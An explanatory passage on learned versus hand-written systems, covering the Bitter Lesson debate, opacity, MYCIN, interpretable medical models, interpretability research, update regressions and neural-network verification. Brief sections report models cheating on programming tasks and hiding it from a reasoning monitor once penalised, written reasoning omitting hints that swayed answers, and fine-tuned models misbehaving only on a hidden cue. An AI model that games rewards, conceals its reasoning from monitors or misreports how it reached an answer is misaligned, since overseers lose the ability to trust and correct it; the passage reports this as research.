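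The training set had about six variables for every family, so a complex model could easily overfit. But the teams' predictions were closer to one another than to the truth, and the same families were hard to predict with any method, which suggests that the data lacked the information that would have helped. More families might still have changed the result, and Salganik and colleagues caution that the result covers six outcomes in one study. They advise policymakers to check whether a complex model predicts better than a simple one, or an expert, before paying for it.

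### Tasks with an exact procedure

The multiplication method taught in schools gives the right answer for all 810 million pairs of a five-digit and a four-digit number. A network that learned from worked examples and got each of nine digits in the answer right 99.9% of the time would get about one product in 110 wrong. As with payroll tax, training could at best match the written method, which takes only a few lines of code and needs much less computation to run.

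Developers of language models often let the model hand arithmetic to ordinary software. Asked for 48,273 × 9,164, a model can write a line of Python, have an interpreter run it and copy the result, 442,373,772, into its answer. Current models can do many such calculations unaided, but the program's arithmetic doesn't become less reliable as the numbers get longer. Learning is still needed to understand the question. If someone describes a payroll problem in a rambling email, no hand-written rule will reliably find the right wages and tax rate in it. If the model picks out the wrong rate, the answer will be wrong even though the program's arithmetic is correct.

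### The "Bitter Lesson"

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, drew a general conclusion from seventy years of such comparisons. He argued that researchers like to build their own understanding of a task into a program, which is satisfying and helps at first, but the gains later level off and the built-in knowledge can even hold the program back. Meanwhile computation keeps getting cheaper, and methods that can use more of it overtake the hand-built ones. He named two such methods, search and learning. The program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 relied on deep search and hardly learned at all. In Go the winners used search and learning from self-play, and in speech recognition statistical methods beat programs built around words, phonemes and the human vocal tract.

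In Sutton's scheme, Stockfish's hand-written search and its network are both winning methods, and only the list of chess concepts loses. The program's history up to 2023 fits his essay closely, but the threat inputs of 2026 are harder to reconcile with it. Sutton's essay could explain them, since he wrote that human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve when the amount of computation is fixed, and a chess program has a fixed amount of time in a match. But by that reasoning any success for built-in knowledge can be counted as short-term, and Sutton never specifies how long the long run is.

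The argument assumes that computation can produce more labelled examples, as it does in chess. In the life-outcomes contest, the teams could use as much computation as they could afford, but it helped them little because it couldn't produce data on more families. Multiplication is a different kind of exception, because people already have the complete method and a program has nothing left to discover.

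Six days after Sutton's essay appeared, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2019) disagreed with it in *A Better Lesson*. His main objection was that learning only moves the human work elsewhere, because people still design the convolutional network, collect the data and choose the labels. He also described a network that mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a speed limit sign. People know that stop signs are red, and in his view, adding millions of images to teach a network about colour is just as much "building knowledge in" as writing the colour processing by hand.

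Stockfish supports the first half of this claim. Volunteers designed a network that takes little computation to update, chose its inputs, wrote the training recipes and built the system for testing each change. The second half goes too far. Somebody had to think of every term in the old score, but in the DeepMind experiment a program that people had written once made all 15.3 billion labels, so no one had to think about each label.

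Brooks wanted to count the total cost of a solution, including electricity, and warned that only very large companies could afford to train many of the biggest networks. His warning fits today's largest language models, but not Stockfish, which volunteers develop and which runs on ordinary processors. Even Leela, which now supplies Stockfish's labels, is trained on a distributed network of contributors' computers, according to *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025).

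The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Game over for pure LLMs*, calls Sutton's thesis "overstated". He summarises it as the claim that progress has always come from scaling and never from hand engineering. This is a little stronger than Sutton's essay, which granted that built-in knowledge helps for a time. Marcus favours innate constraints and "neurosymbolic" systems, which combine networks with explicit symbols and rules. In Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson* (2026), he argues that AI companies have quietly begun to use symbolic methods, for instance in Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code.

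Marcus's case is strongest where exactness matters, as in arithmetic or the repetition rule in chess. Stockfish, which uses a learned score inside a written search, also looks like the kind of hybrid he recommends, but it fits Sutton's view equally well because search is one of Sutton's two general methods. They disagree about how much subject knowledge should go into the learned part. On that question, the threat inputs slightly favour Marcus, while the discarded quarter of the code favours Sutton.

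### Sutton on learning from people

Many developers of language models took the essay as support for training larger models on more text. Sutton himself is less sure that language models are an instance of the lesson. In *Richard Sutton*, an interview published in September 2025, he told Dwarkesh Patel that they use massive computation but are also a way of putting in a great deal of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from experience, by acting and seeing what follows, to overtake them. In his view, training a system on what a person did in some situation teaches it to imitate people but gives it no goal by which to judge whether an action was right. He added that supervised learning doesn't occur in nature, since squirrels learn about the world without going to school.

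Patel objected that imitation might be a good starting point, since rewards can only improve a model that already gets some answers right. Sutton agreed that this was possible in principle, but said that in practice researchers who start from human knowledge get locked into it. He repeated the point in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, where he called language models both a positive and a negative example of his lesson, because they improved enormously with more computation but may now run out of human text. By then he had a commercial stake in the answer, having co-founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn from their own experience.

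Chess gives him some support. Leela's self-taught network outplayed the one trained on Stockfish's labels by 119 points when neither used search, though the two also differed in design and in the information they received about the game. The current Stockfish is trained by supervised learning on labels from a self-taught network, the reverse of the order Patel described. Both routes depend on chess games ending in a definite result within minutes, at almost no cost, whereas a model that advises a patient may never receive feedback on whether the advice was good.

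## Can people tell how a trained system reaches its outputs?

Turing expected the teacher of a learning machine to be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though the teacher might still predict its behaviour to some extent. He contrasted this with ordinary computing, where the programmer struggles to keep a clear mental picture of the machine's state at every moment.

Asking whether people can tell how a system reaches its outputs can mean asking whether they can see its mechanism, understand it, or know why it is right. Anyone can see the mechanism of the email filter, which consists of two weights, 1 for each prize word and −2 for each familiar name. A reader can also understand it, and work out without running it that a message needs more than two prize words for every familiar name to count as spam. But nothing in the filter shows why one name should offset two prize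 words. In a network with billions of weights, a developer can see every number but understand very little of what the numbers do together.

### Opacity in the model and in its training

*How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) distinguishes prediction opacity from learning opacity. Prediction opacity means that people don't know which patterns in the world a finished model has picked up. Learning opacity means that they don't understand how the weights changed during training. The email filter has no prediction opacity, but its user may not know why training stopped at −2 rather than −4.

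A researcher with the code, settings and data has a complete description of the training process and can rerun it, but she usually can't predict what a change to it will do. This learning opacity is therefore not caused by secrecy. Stein and Raidl trace it to three properties of training.

A small change in the starting point can greatly change the result. Stein and Raidl illustrate this with a formula from population biology that repeatedly replaces a number x with 4x(1 − x). Starting from 0.51, the tenth result is 0.530. Starting from 0.52, it is 0.996. The way developers draw a network's random starting weights can matter similarly. Stein and Raidl cite one experiment in which a network learned its task with one distribution of starting weights but failed with another that differed in a single parameter.

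Another obstacle is feedback between the weights during training. In the small network with one hidden unit, the gradient for the weight u1 contains v, and the gradient for v contains h, which depends on u1. Each weight's next change therefore depends on the current values of the others. Researchers can rarely solve such a system on paper, so they run experiments and generalise from the results, with the usual risks of bad statistics.

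What a model learns also depends on the details of its training data and their order. In one study that Stein and Raidl cite, an imperceptible change to a single training image reversed a model's answers on 16 of 30 test images.

They argue that these properties are part of how networks learn, so removing them would produce a different kind of system. They conclude that some sources of opacity may be irreducible, and write that, apart from building readable models from the start, the search for ways to reduce opacity "might be a pipe dream".

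The examples support the premises better than the conclusion. A process can be unpredictable in detail and still follow regularities that people can learn. Stein and Raidl themselves give the example of ecologists, who cannot follow every hunt but can describe how predator and prey numbers rise and fall. The research on starting weights also helped explain why learning can stall. Certain choices push units into a range where their output barely changes, so the gradients passing through them nearly vanish. Developers now choose starting weights that avoid this. Stein and Raidl allow for such progress when they suggest looking for the right coarser level of description, and the evidence supports no claim stronger than their "may".

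People can see what a weight of −2 does without knowing how training arrived at it, so a learning process that is hard to follow does not make the finished model unreadable.

### What MYCIN could explain

People often cite rule-based systems as the transparent alternative, and MYCIN gave better explanations than most. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes how it produced them. During a consultation, the program built a tree that recorded each goal, the rules it had tried for that goal, and the condition at which any rule had failed. When a physician typed WHY in reply to a question, the program printed the rule that needed the answer and marked which of its conditions it had already established. A second WHY moved one level up the tree, to the goal that the rule served. HOW moved down the tree. If a physician asked how the program had determined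 that an organism was Gram-negative, it might cite the physician's own answer to question 11.

These explanations were faithful, because the program printed the same rules it had used, but they left out the reasons for the rules. William Clancey, who joined the project in 1975, was puzzled by a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under 8. In Clancey (1993), *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, he recalls that he knew what all the words meant but still couldn't see why the rule was correct.

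MYCIN's tetracycline rule exists because the drug binds to growing bone and permanently blackens the teeth, but the program contained no trace of this reason. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (Clancey, 1982) shows that MYCIN could explain itself only in terms of its rules and goals, so asking WHY about the tetracycline rule could only produce other rules. A physician who knows that the drug discolours teeth and that the infection may kill can decide to break the rule, but MYCIN had no basis for such a decision.

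The rules also left out some of their authors' reasoning. One rule checks whether the patient is over 17 and then whether the patient is an alcoholic. The age condition is there because the authors assumed that children are not alcoholics, but in the rule it looks the same as a medical finding. The order of questions could also mislead, because the program tried the rules for a given goal in numerical order and often had no medical reason to ask about one thing before another.

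Clancey found these gaps when he built GUIDON, a program meant to teach medical students with MYCIN's rules. He then worked on a successor, NEOMYCIN, which stated the hidden structure explicitly. Working out what the original authors had meant took many hours of meetings with them. He reports that people who had not written the rules found them difficult to modify. His account covers one project, and he was building a replacement, but DEC's engineers had similar trouble with XCON.

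The physicians were not much better at giving reasons. When Clancey's group asked them to justify rules they believed and followed, they often couldn't, or they answered so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not reporting steps they had consciously taken. Some of the reasons they did give were wrong. Medical students used to learn that low sugar in the spinal fluid points to bacterial meningitis because bacteria eat glucose. Research has discredited this explanation, but it still helps students remember the rule. The explanations that language models give can also be useful without being true.

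### Models simple enough to read

A learned model can be as easy to read as a written rule if the developer restricts its form. The best-known argument for doing so comes from a mid-1990s project that trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die. Hospitals could then admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, recounts why a project to predict deaths from pneumonia decided against neural networks, even though they were the most accurate method. A less accurate method, which learned if-then rules from the same kind of records, had produced a rule that patients with asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. This pattern was true in the data because hospitals had usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where the treatment was so effective that they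 died less often than other patients.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20% of asthmatics with pneumonia would die at home but only 5% die in intensive care, and that the average for all patients is 11%. The records then contain a death rate of 5% for asthmatics, and a model that predicts 5% is accurate. But to decide whom it can safely send home, the hospital needs the 20% figure, which the labels don't contain.

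The networks had almost certainly learned the same pattern. The team could have dealt with it, for instance by dropping the asthma feature, but could not tell what other such patterns the networks had learned. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received extra care and so appeared to be at low risk. The team chose logistic regression, the same kind of model as the email filter with a probability as its output. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but a person could correct that by changing one weight.

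Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, which covered 14,199 patients with 46 features each. They used an additive model, which replaces each weight with a curve:

z = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₄₆(x₄₆) + a few terms fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

As in the filter, a higher z means a higher probability, here of death. Training determines the shape of every curve, and a reader can look at each one on a graph. The curve for age runs from −0.25 for patients under 50 to about 0.35 for those over 85. If everything else is equal, that difference of 0.6 multiplies the odds of dying by e^0.6, or about 1.8. The terms with two features allow for combinations such as age and cancer. The model kept ten of the 1,035 possible pairs, so it has 56 graphs in total.

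The asthma graph again showed a lower risk, and a doctor could delete or redraw it. Two other graphs showed lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients had also received earlier or more aggressive care. The heart rate graph was oddly flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute because the data contained no patients in that range. Whoever compiled the records had entered every normal or unmeasured heart rate as 0, which was the value for 91% of the patients.

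People who knew how hospitals treat asthma had to recognise that the asthma graph was dangerous, because the graphs did not give the reasons for the patterns they showed. If they redraw it, they must also choose the new value, since the records contain little about asthmatics who went home. Reading the graphs is also slow. A model in the same study predicted hospital readmissions from thousands of features, and few doctors will study that many graphs.

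### Does readability cost accuracy?

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that people must give up accuracy to get a readable model. Her claim mainly concerns structured data, meaning tables whose columns are meaningful in themselves, such as age or blood pressure. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, she found that different learning methods differed by at most 1%. The team gained more from reading the models, finding errors in the data and starting again.

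COMPAS is a commercial program that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 entries per person. A model with three rules about age and past crimes, learned from data, was equally accurate. Longer forms are also more likely to contain mistakes. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, a form with 130 entries has a 73% chance (1 − 0.99¹³⁰) of containing at least one mistake.

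Newer comparisons mostly support her on additive models. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) tested the explainable boosting machine, a descendant of the pneumonia model, against leading black-box models on 40 datasets, 24 of them real-world. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) found a larger gap and describes it as a real loss of accuracy. The table gives the AUC, the ranking measure that Zech and colleagues used for chest X-rays.

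| Prediction task | Additive model | Best black box tested |
|---|---|---|
| Death from pneumonia | 0.8576 | 0.8493 |
| Readmission to hospital within 30 days | 0.7833 | 0.7835 |
| 24 real-world datasets, average | 0.9080 | 0.9094 |
| The 2026 study that found a cost | 0.900 | 0.917 |

The first row leaves out the neural networks of the 1990s. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* reports that the additive model performed as well as the best of them. In the last row, the black box correctly ranks 17 more out of every 1,000 pairs of a positive and a negative case. Whether that improvement is worth the loss of readability depends on the decision being made.

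Simpler readable models can lose much more. On the 24 real-world datasets, methods that produce short lists of rules scored between 0.898 and 0.900, about one point below the black boxes. *XNNTab* (2025) compares models on seven datasets by macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that counts every category equally. On one dataset, logistic regression scored 0.358, a decision tree 0.932 and the black box XGBoost 0.974. Logistic regression can only add up weighted features, which evidently didn't suit that task. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tested sixteen readable methods on 216 datasets and found that those explicitly aiming for a sparse structure take significantly longer to train.

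None of this evidence covers photographs or text. An additive model of a photograph would have one graph for each pixel, and the graphs would be readable but as useless as the three-pixel rule for "cat". Rudin argues that developers can make image networks somewhat readable without losing accuracy, but no readable model comes close to the abilities of today's large language models.

### Explanations from outside

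Developers who want to keep a black-box model can fit a simpler model to its outputs and present that as the explanation. LIME, a popular method, makes many small changes to one input, records how the output changes, and fits a weighted sum of the input's features that approximates the model's output near that input. For a rejected loan, the weights might show that income mattered most.

Rudin objects that a second model fitted to explain a black box must be wrong somewhere, because if it always agreed with the black box, people could use it instead. Even good agreement does not show that the two models work in the same way. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a weighted sum to COMPAS's scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused the program of depending on race. But race is correlated with age and criminal history in these data, so a model that uses only age and criminal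 history would produce the same result. Rudin argues that a summary of COMPAS's outputs can't show whether the program depends on race, and she does not claim to know that it ignores race.

For images, the usual explanation is a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that most affect the output. Rudin shows two nearly identical maps for one photograph of a dog, one for the answer "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's trained weights with random ones and drew the maps again. With some methods the maps hardly changed, so those maps can't have shown much about what the network had learned.

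The software that produces explanations can also be wrong without anyone noticing. During the work for *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, the researchers at first read the wrong part of LIME's output. This reversed every explanation, so features that raised the prediction appeared to lower it. They caught the error during development and added a test using a model whose behaviour they knew. A doctor who saw only the finished explanations would have had little chance of catching it.

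Their verdict is more favourable than Rudin's. They turned the explanations into a predictor and measured how far it fell short of the black box. The gap was small on their datasets, and they conclude that a black box with explanations keeps its accuracy and gives up little of what a readable model would have shown. This is good evidence about general trends, such as whether risk rises with age, but weaker evidence about whether the explanation of one patient's score is right.

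In *NeuroRule*, Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen (2026) go further and translate a whole network into if-then rules. They train a small network on medical data, then use a program to evolve sets of rules, keeping those whose answers most often match the network's. A second score favours sets with fewer conditions. They report that the rules sometimes predict better than the network, particularly on patients with extreme values. That makes the rules a good replacement for the network but a worse description of it, because they must disagree with the network wherever they predict better.

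### Reading a network after training

Some researchers try to avoid the problem of imitation by working out what the weights do, which is called mechanistic interpretability. Pomerleau did this on a small scale when he examined ALVINN's hidden units and found that the network relied on a ditch to steer.

Nick Cammarata and colleagues studied a group of units in an image network that seemed to respond to curves. Units in earlier layers respond to short lines at particular angles. The researchers found that each curve unit had positive weights for lines that followed its arc and negative weights for lines that cut across it. In 2021 they tested this account by replacing the learned curve detectors with ones whose weights they had written by hand. The replacements recovered part of the accuracy that the network lost when the learned detectors were removed. Few explanations of a network have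 passed such a demanding test, and someone who can rebuild a part has probably understood it. But this explanation covers only about ten of the network's thousands of units.

Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) worked out nearly everything that a very small network does. They had trained it to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. Arithmetic on a clock works the same way with 12 instead of 113, since five hours after 9 o'clock it is 2 o'clock. The network turned out to treat numbers as angles and to add them with a rule from trigonometry:

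cos(a + b) = cos a · cos b − sin a · sin b

sin(a + b) = sin a · cos b + cos a · sin b

On a clock face, 9 is at an angle of 270°, which has a cosine of 0 and a sine of −1. 5 o'clock is at 150°, which has a cosine of −0.866 and a sine of 0.5. The formulas for the cosine and sine of a sum give 0.5 and 0.866, which correspond to 60°, or 2 o'clock. The network then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the difference between its angle and the angle of the sum. The right answer gets 1, and its neighbours get 0.866.

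With 113 numbers on the dial, the right answer's neighbours would score 0.998, too close to 1 for the network to choose reliably. The network therefore uses several dials that turn at different speeds. Numbers that are neighbours on one dial are far apart on another, and only the right answer scores 1 on all of them. Nanda and colleagues checked their account by deleting parts of the network's activity. The network failed when they deleted the speeds they had identified, but deleting the others did no harm.

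Nobody had designed or expected this method, and a programmer would have done the task in a single line of code. Not all networks trained on the same task use it. Later in 2023, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues showed that modest changes to the design or settings can lead to a different algorithm, which they called the "pizza" to distinguish it from the first, the "clock". An explanation of how one network works may therefore not apply to another, as Stein and Raidl's argument about sensitivity would suggest.

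#### Language models

Language models are much harder to interpret, partly because a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published studies of the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a second network to rewrite the model's internal activity in terms of millions of features, only a few of which are active at any time, and then traced which features had influenced an answer. When the model had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, features for Texas became active and raised the score of "Austin". When the researchers replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". Like the OpenAI experiment with the "persona" feature, this is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the supposed cause and saw the answer change.

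Anthropic's researchers said the method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then they saw only part of what the model was doing. The second network also only approximates the first, with errors of its own, so Rudin's objection to explanations from outside applies here, though it is weaker where an experiment on the original model confirms the result.

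In November 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI reported training small language models with nearly all the weights forced to zero. Because so few connections remained, they could trace complete circuits for simple tasks, such as closing a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it. These models need far more computation than ordinary ones to reach the same ability. The work fits Stein and Raidl's view that the surest way to reduce opacity is to build for readability from the start.

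Other results are discouraging. In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to detect harmful requests using the kind of features Anthropic had traced. A plain weighted sum of the model's internal activity did better, especially on kinds of request absent from the training set, and the team moved resources away from the feature-based method. In the same year, Thomas Heap and colleagues extracted features from language models with random weights. These features scored about as well as those from trained models on the standard automatic measure of interpretability. A convincing description of a feature is therefore weak evidence that the feature reflects something the model learned, unless changing the feature has the predicted effect.

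### Can a model explain itself?

Asking a language model to explain an output would be much easier than other methods, but the model produces its explanation in the same way as any other text, by predicting tokens. MYCIN's answers to WHY and HOW were reliable because they came from its record of the rules it had used, and a language model keeps no such record.

Anthropic researchers compared Claude's explanation of how it adds with what they could see of the mechanism. When Claude adds 36 and 59, one group of features estimates the size of the sum while another works out its last digit. If the estimate is between 88 and 97 and the last digit is 5, the answer must be 95. When asked how it had done the sum, Claude described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9, write 5 and carry 1. That method gives the right answer, and it is how people explain addition in the texts Claude learned from.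 Training produced the skill and the explanation separately, and nothing made them match.

Today's models often write out long reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning can leave out what influenced the answer. Another Anthropic study in 2025 added hints to questions, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C. When a hint changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, the model's reasoning mentioned the hint only about 25% of the time.

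Written reasoning is still useful evidence, because on a long problem a model often has to write down intermediate results to use them later. OpenAI reported in 2025 that a second model monitoring for cheating on programming tasks caught far more of it when it could read this reasoning than when it saw only the actions. But when the researchers penalised the monitored model for reasoning openly about cheating, it learned to stop mentioning it and kept cheating. Reward and punishment can therefore make a model's written reasoning less truthful while appearing to improve it.

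"Monitorability" is how well someone can tell what a model is doing by reading its reasoning. In September 2026 OpenAI reported reduced monitorability in GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model. A developer who can spot trouble in one model's reasoning therefore can't assume the same check will work on its successor.

People's accounts of their own reasoning have a similar weakness, as Clancey's physicians showed. But a hospital can check a physician's stated reasons against years of training, colleagues' opinions and a record of past cases, while users of a new model often have little besides its output.

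### When a good record is enough

Some philosophers think people are too strict in requiring that trained systems be explainable. Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine often relies on treatments that work in ways nobody understands. Physicians prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before researchers found out how it relieves pain, and they had good reason to, because they had seen that it worked. London thinks a well-tested but opaque model should be judged the same way, and that a plausible explanation of how something works can be worse than none if it leads people to skip testing it.

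Test results are convincing when the test closely matches the use. After 100,000 games, people can tell without interpreting Stockfish's network that it plays better than the hand-written scoring function. The specialists who rated MYCIN's prescriptions did not see its reasons.

The pneumonia models are a harder case because they would have passed any test on records from the same hospitals, where asthmatics really did survive more often. Such a test measures who dies under the usual care, but the hospital wanted to know who would die without it. London would test the decision itself, in a trial that sends patients home based on the model's predictions. That trial would eventually have exposed the asthma pattern, but only through the deaths of asthmatics who should have been in intensive care. A doctor looking at the asthma graph could have found the pattern before any patients went home.

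## How is a trained behaviour checked and corrected?

A doctor who finds the asthma pattern in an additive model can remove it by redrawing one curve. Most faults in trained systems are harder to remove, because no single number or curve in the model corresponds to them.

In ordinary software, a programmer can edit the faulty line. Other code may depend on that line, which makes every edit harder in a rule set as large as XCON's, but the programmer can search for the places that use it. Developers usually correct a trained model by adding correctly labelled examples of the failure and training it again.

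### How a repair can break something else

The email filter with w1 = 1 and w2 = −2 lets through a spam message with five prize words and three familiar names, because the message scores 5 − 6 = −1. The user marks it as spam, and retraining moves w2 to −1.6. The message now scores 5 − 4.8 = 0.2, so the filter catches it, and it still classifies the four original emails correctly. But the score of a friend's newsletter about a prize draw, with seven prize words and four familiar names, rises from 7 − 8 = −1 to 7 − 6.4 = 0.6, so the filter now wrongly marks it as spam. The newsletter wasn't in the training set, so the user had no warning.

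A programmer could have written a rule that blocks the spammer's address, which would affect only mail from that address.

Researchers call a right answer that turns wrong after an update a negative flip. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines the negative flip rate over N test cases as

NFR = (1/N) Σᵢ 1(the new answer to case i is wrong and the old one was right)

where 1(…) equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) compares the measurement to regression testing, in which programmers rerun a fixed set of cases after every change to a program. It found negative flips throughout a standard collection of language tasks.

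Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared successive releases of open language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The table shows some of their results. The denominator in the last column is the number of answers that were right before the update, not all N cases.

| Update | Test | Change in accuracy | Right before | Of these, wrong after |
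|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 | MMLU-Pro, multiple choice | +8.2 points | 999 | 274 (27.4%) |
| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 | MMLU-Pro, multiple choice | −0.6 points | 951 | 277 (29.1%) |
| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 | GSM8K, school mathematics | +9.2 points | 1,075 | 45 (4.2%) |
| Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 | GSM8K, school mathematics | +12.7 points | 559 | 132 (23.6%) |
| Gemma 1.1 to Gemma 2 | HumanEval, programming | +18.3 points | 67 | 17 (25.4%) |

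In the first row, the new model got about 520 questions right that the old one had got wrong, but got 274 wrong that the old one had got right. Some of those 274 were probably lucky guesses by the old model, which was right on only a third of the 3,000 questions. The changed answers were concentrated among questions where the old model had little confidence. Mistral also lost nearly a quarter of its right answers on the mathematics test, where luck is a poor explanation because the model has to produce a number.

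A new release changes far more than a single repair would, so these figures don't measure the side effects of one repair. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) is closer to that case because it studies updates in which developers add new examples to an existing training set. The obvious method, fine-tuning the original pretrained model on the old and new examples together, produced a high rate of negative flips. The proposed remedy, as the title indicates, is to use weights between those of the old and new models.

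As another remedy, Sheng and Lu had the old model answer the 10% of questions most at risk of a flip. In the three cases they present, with the warning signal chosen in hindsight, accuracy changed by −0.3, 0 and +1.8 percentage points. The 1.8-point gain represents three more correct programs out of 164.

### Goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company repaired a large commercial model. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. The increase looked harmless until GPT-5.4 used the word even more often. Staff then noticed that an optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of uses of the word, about 78 times the rate per response in the rest of ChatGPT.

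To find out why goblins had become more common in its models' outputs, OpenAI compared outputs from training that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same tasks that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets, a reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the outputs with those words. OpenAI applied this reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but goblins also became more common without those instructions, by nearly the same proportion. One likely reason is that some of the model's own outputs became examples for later fine-tuning. OpenAI found many goblins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5.

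OpenAI retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it still showed the behaviour. OpenAI added a written instruction to Codex, its programming tool, to suppress the behaviour there.

The engineers had to work backwards from statistics about the model's outputs, because they could not search its weights for "goblin" as a programmer would search source code. Several months passed between the first check and the diagnosis. The fault was unusually easy to measure, since a computer can count how often a word appears. If a reward had instead made medical advice slightly too reassuring, the engineers would first have needed a reliable way to recognise the problem.

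### What testing can establish

After a repair, developers have to test the new model, because the old results describe the old weights. Suppose the model fails on a share p of cases. The probability that n independent trials show no failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

A model that fails more than once in a thousand cases has less than a 5% chance of passing 3,000 independent trials, since (1 − 0.001)^3,000 is about 0.05. If developers see no failures in 3,000 trials, they can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. With no failures in n trials, the limit is about 3/n. One failure in 3,000 trials raises the limit to about 0.16%. The earlier formula for the number of training examples gives the same answer for zero failures when the class contains a single rule. That applies here because the developers fixed the model before they drew the test cases.

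Whether a 0.1% failure rate is good enough depends on the use. At that rate, an assistant that answers ten million questions a day could fail up to 10,000 times a day. Aviation regulators expect a failure that would destroy an airliner to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone would require a thousand aircraft to fly nonstop for about 342 years.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the cases the system meets in use. Three thousand frames from one drive show the same road in the same weather, so they provide much less evidence than 3,000 separate trials. Once developers add a failure to the training set, it can no longer serve as a test. Some of the models that Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned looked safe on ordinary questions but misbehaved when a question contained a cue, and testing more ordinary questions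 would not have revealed this. Attackers look for such cues, so a low failure rate on randomly drawn cases is little protection against them.

The same arithmetic applies to written programs if the tester looks only at their inputs and outputs. But a programmer who can read the rule x1 > x2 knows that its output can change only where the two counts are equal, and can test there. Testers of a large network rarely know where its output changes.

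### Proving a property for every input

Formal verification replaces sampling with a proof that covers every input in a stated range. Take a network with one input x between 0 and 1:

h = ReLU(2x − 1)

y = 3h + 1

As x goes from 0 to 1, 2x − 1 goes from −1 to 1. ReLU turns the negative values into 0, so h lies between 0 and 1, and y lies between 1 and 4. This argument covers all of the infinitely many values of x between 0 and 1.

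A computer can carry such limits forward through a network of any size, but they may become too loose to be useful. For example, the small network that recognised mismatched bank mail computes h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) and y = h1 − 2·h2. If x1 and x2 can each be anything from 0 to 1, h1 lies between 0 and 2 and h2 between 0 and 1. Combining these limits puts y between −2 and 2, while its true range is 0 to 1. The calculation allows for h1 = 0 and h2 = 1 at the same time, which can't happen because both units depend on the same sum.

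Splitting the problem into cases removes the error. Let s = x1 + x2. If s is at most 1, then h2 is 0 and y = s. If s is between 1 and 2, then y = s − 2(s − 1) = 2 − s. In both cases y is between 0 and 1.

Within each case the network is a linear formula, for which efficient methods have long existed. But each ReLU that could be either on or off may double the number of cases, so 300 such units could produce 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) identifies this growth as the main difficulty.

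Guy Katz and colleagues reduced the number of cases to check with *Reluplex* (2017), a method that splits a ReLU into cases only when it has to. They tried it on prototype networks for ACAS Xu, the drone version of the ACAS X collision avoidance system. Each network has 300 ReLU units, which made it about ten times as large as any that earlier methods could analyse, and takes five numbers as input, such as the distance and direction of the other aircraft. One requirement was that the network must not report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

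The same networks are now a standard test. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three programs settled all 186 questions about them, proving 139 properties and finding counterexamples to the other 47. The time limits averaged about two minutes. The competition's main track grew to 24 sets of problems in 2026, from the 16 that Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The table lists some of the networks used in 2026.

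| Network | Weights | Property to check |
|---|---|---|
| Drone flight controller | 275 | Flight stays stable within a given region |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Advice meets written safety requirements |
| Wear of aircraft components | 60,000 to 262,000 | The estimated remaining life responds correctly to changes in sensor readings |
| Classifiers for small photographs (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Slight changes to the pixels leave the label unchanged |
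| VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier | 138 million | Changes to anything from one pixel to the whole image leave the label unchanged |

The best program settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track (94%), 1,982 by proof and 1,182 by counterexample. This rate is not an estimate for networks in general, because the people who proposed the problems chose them to suit a competition.

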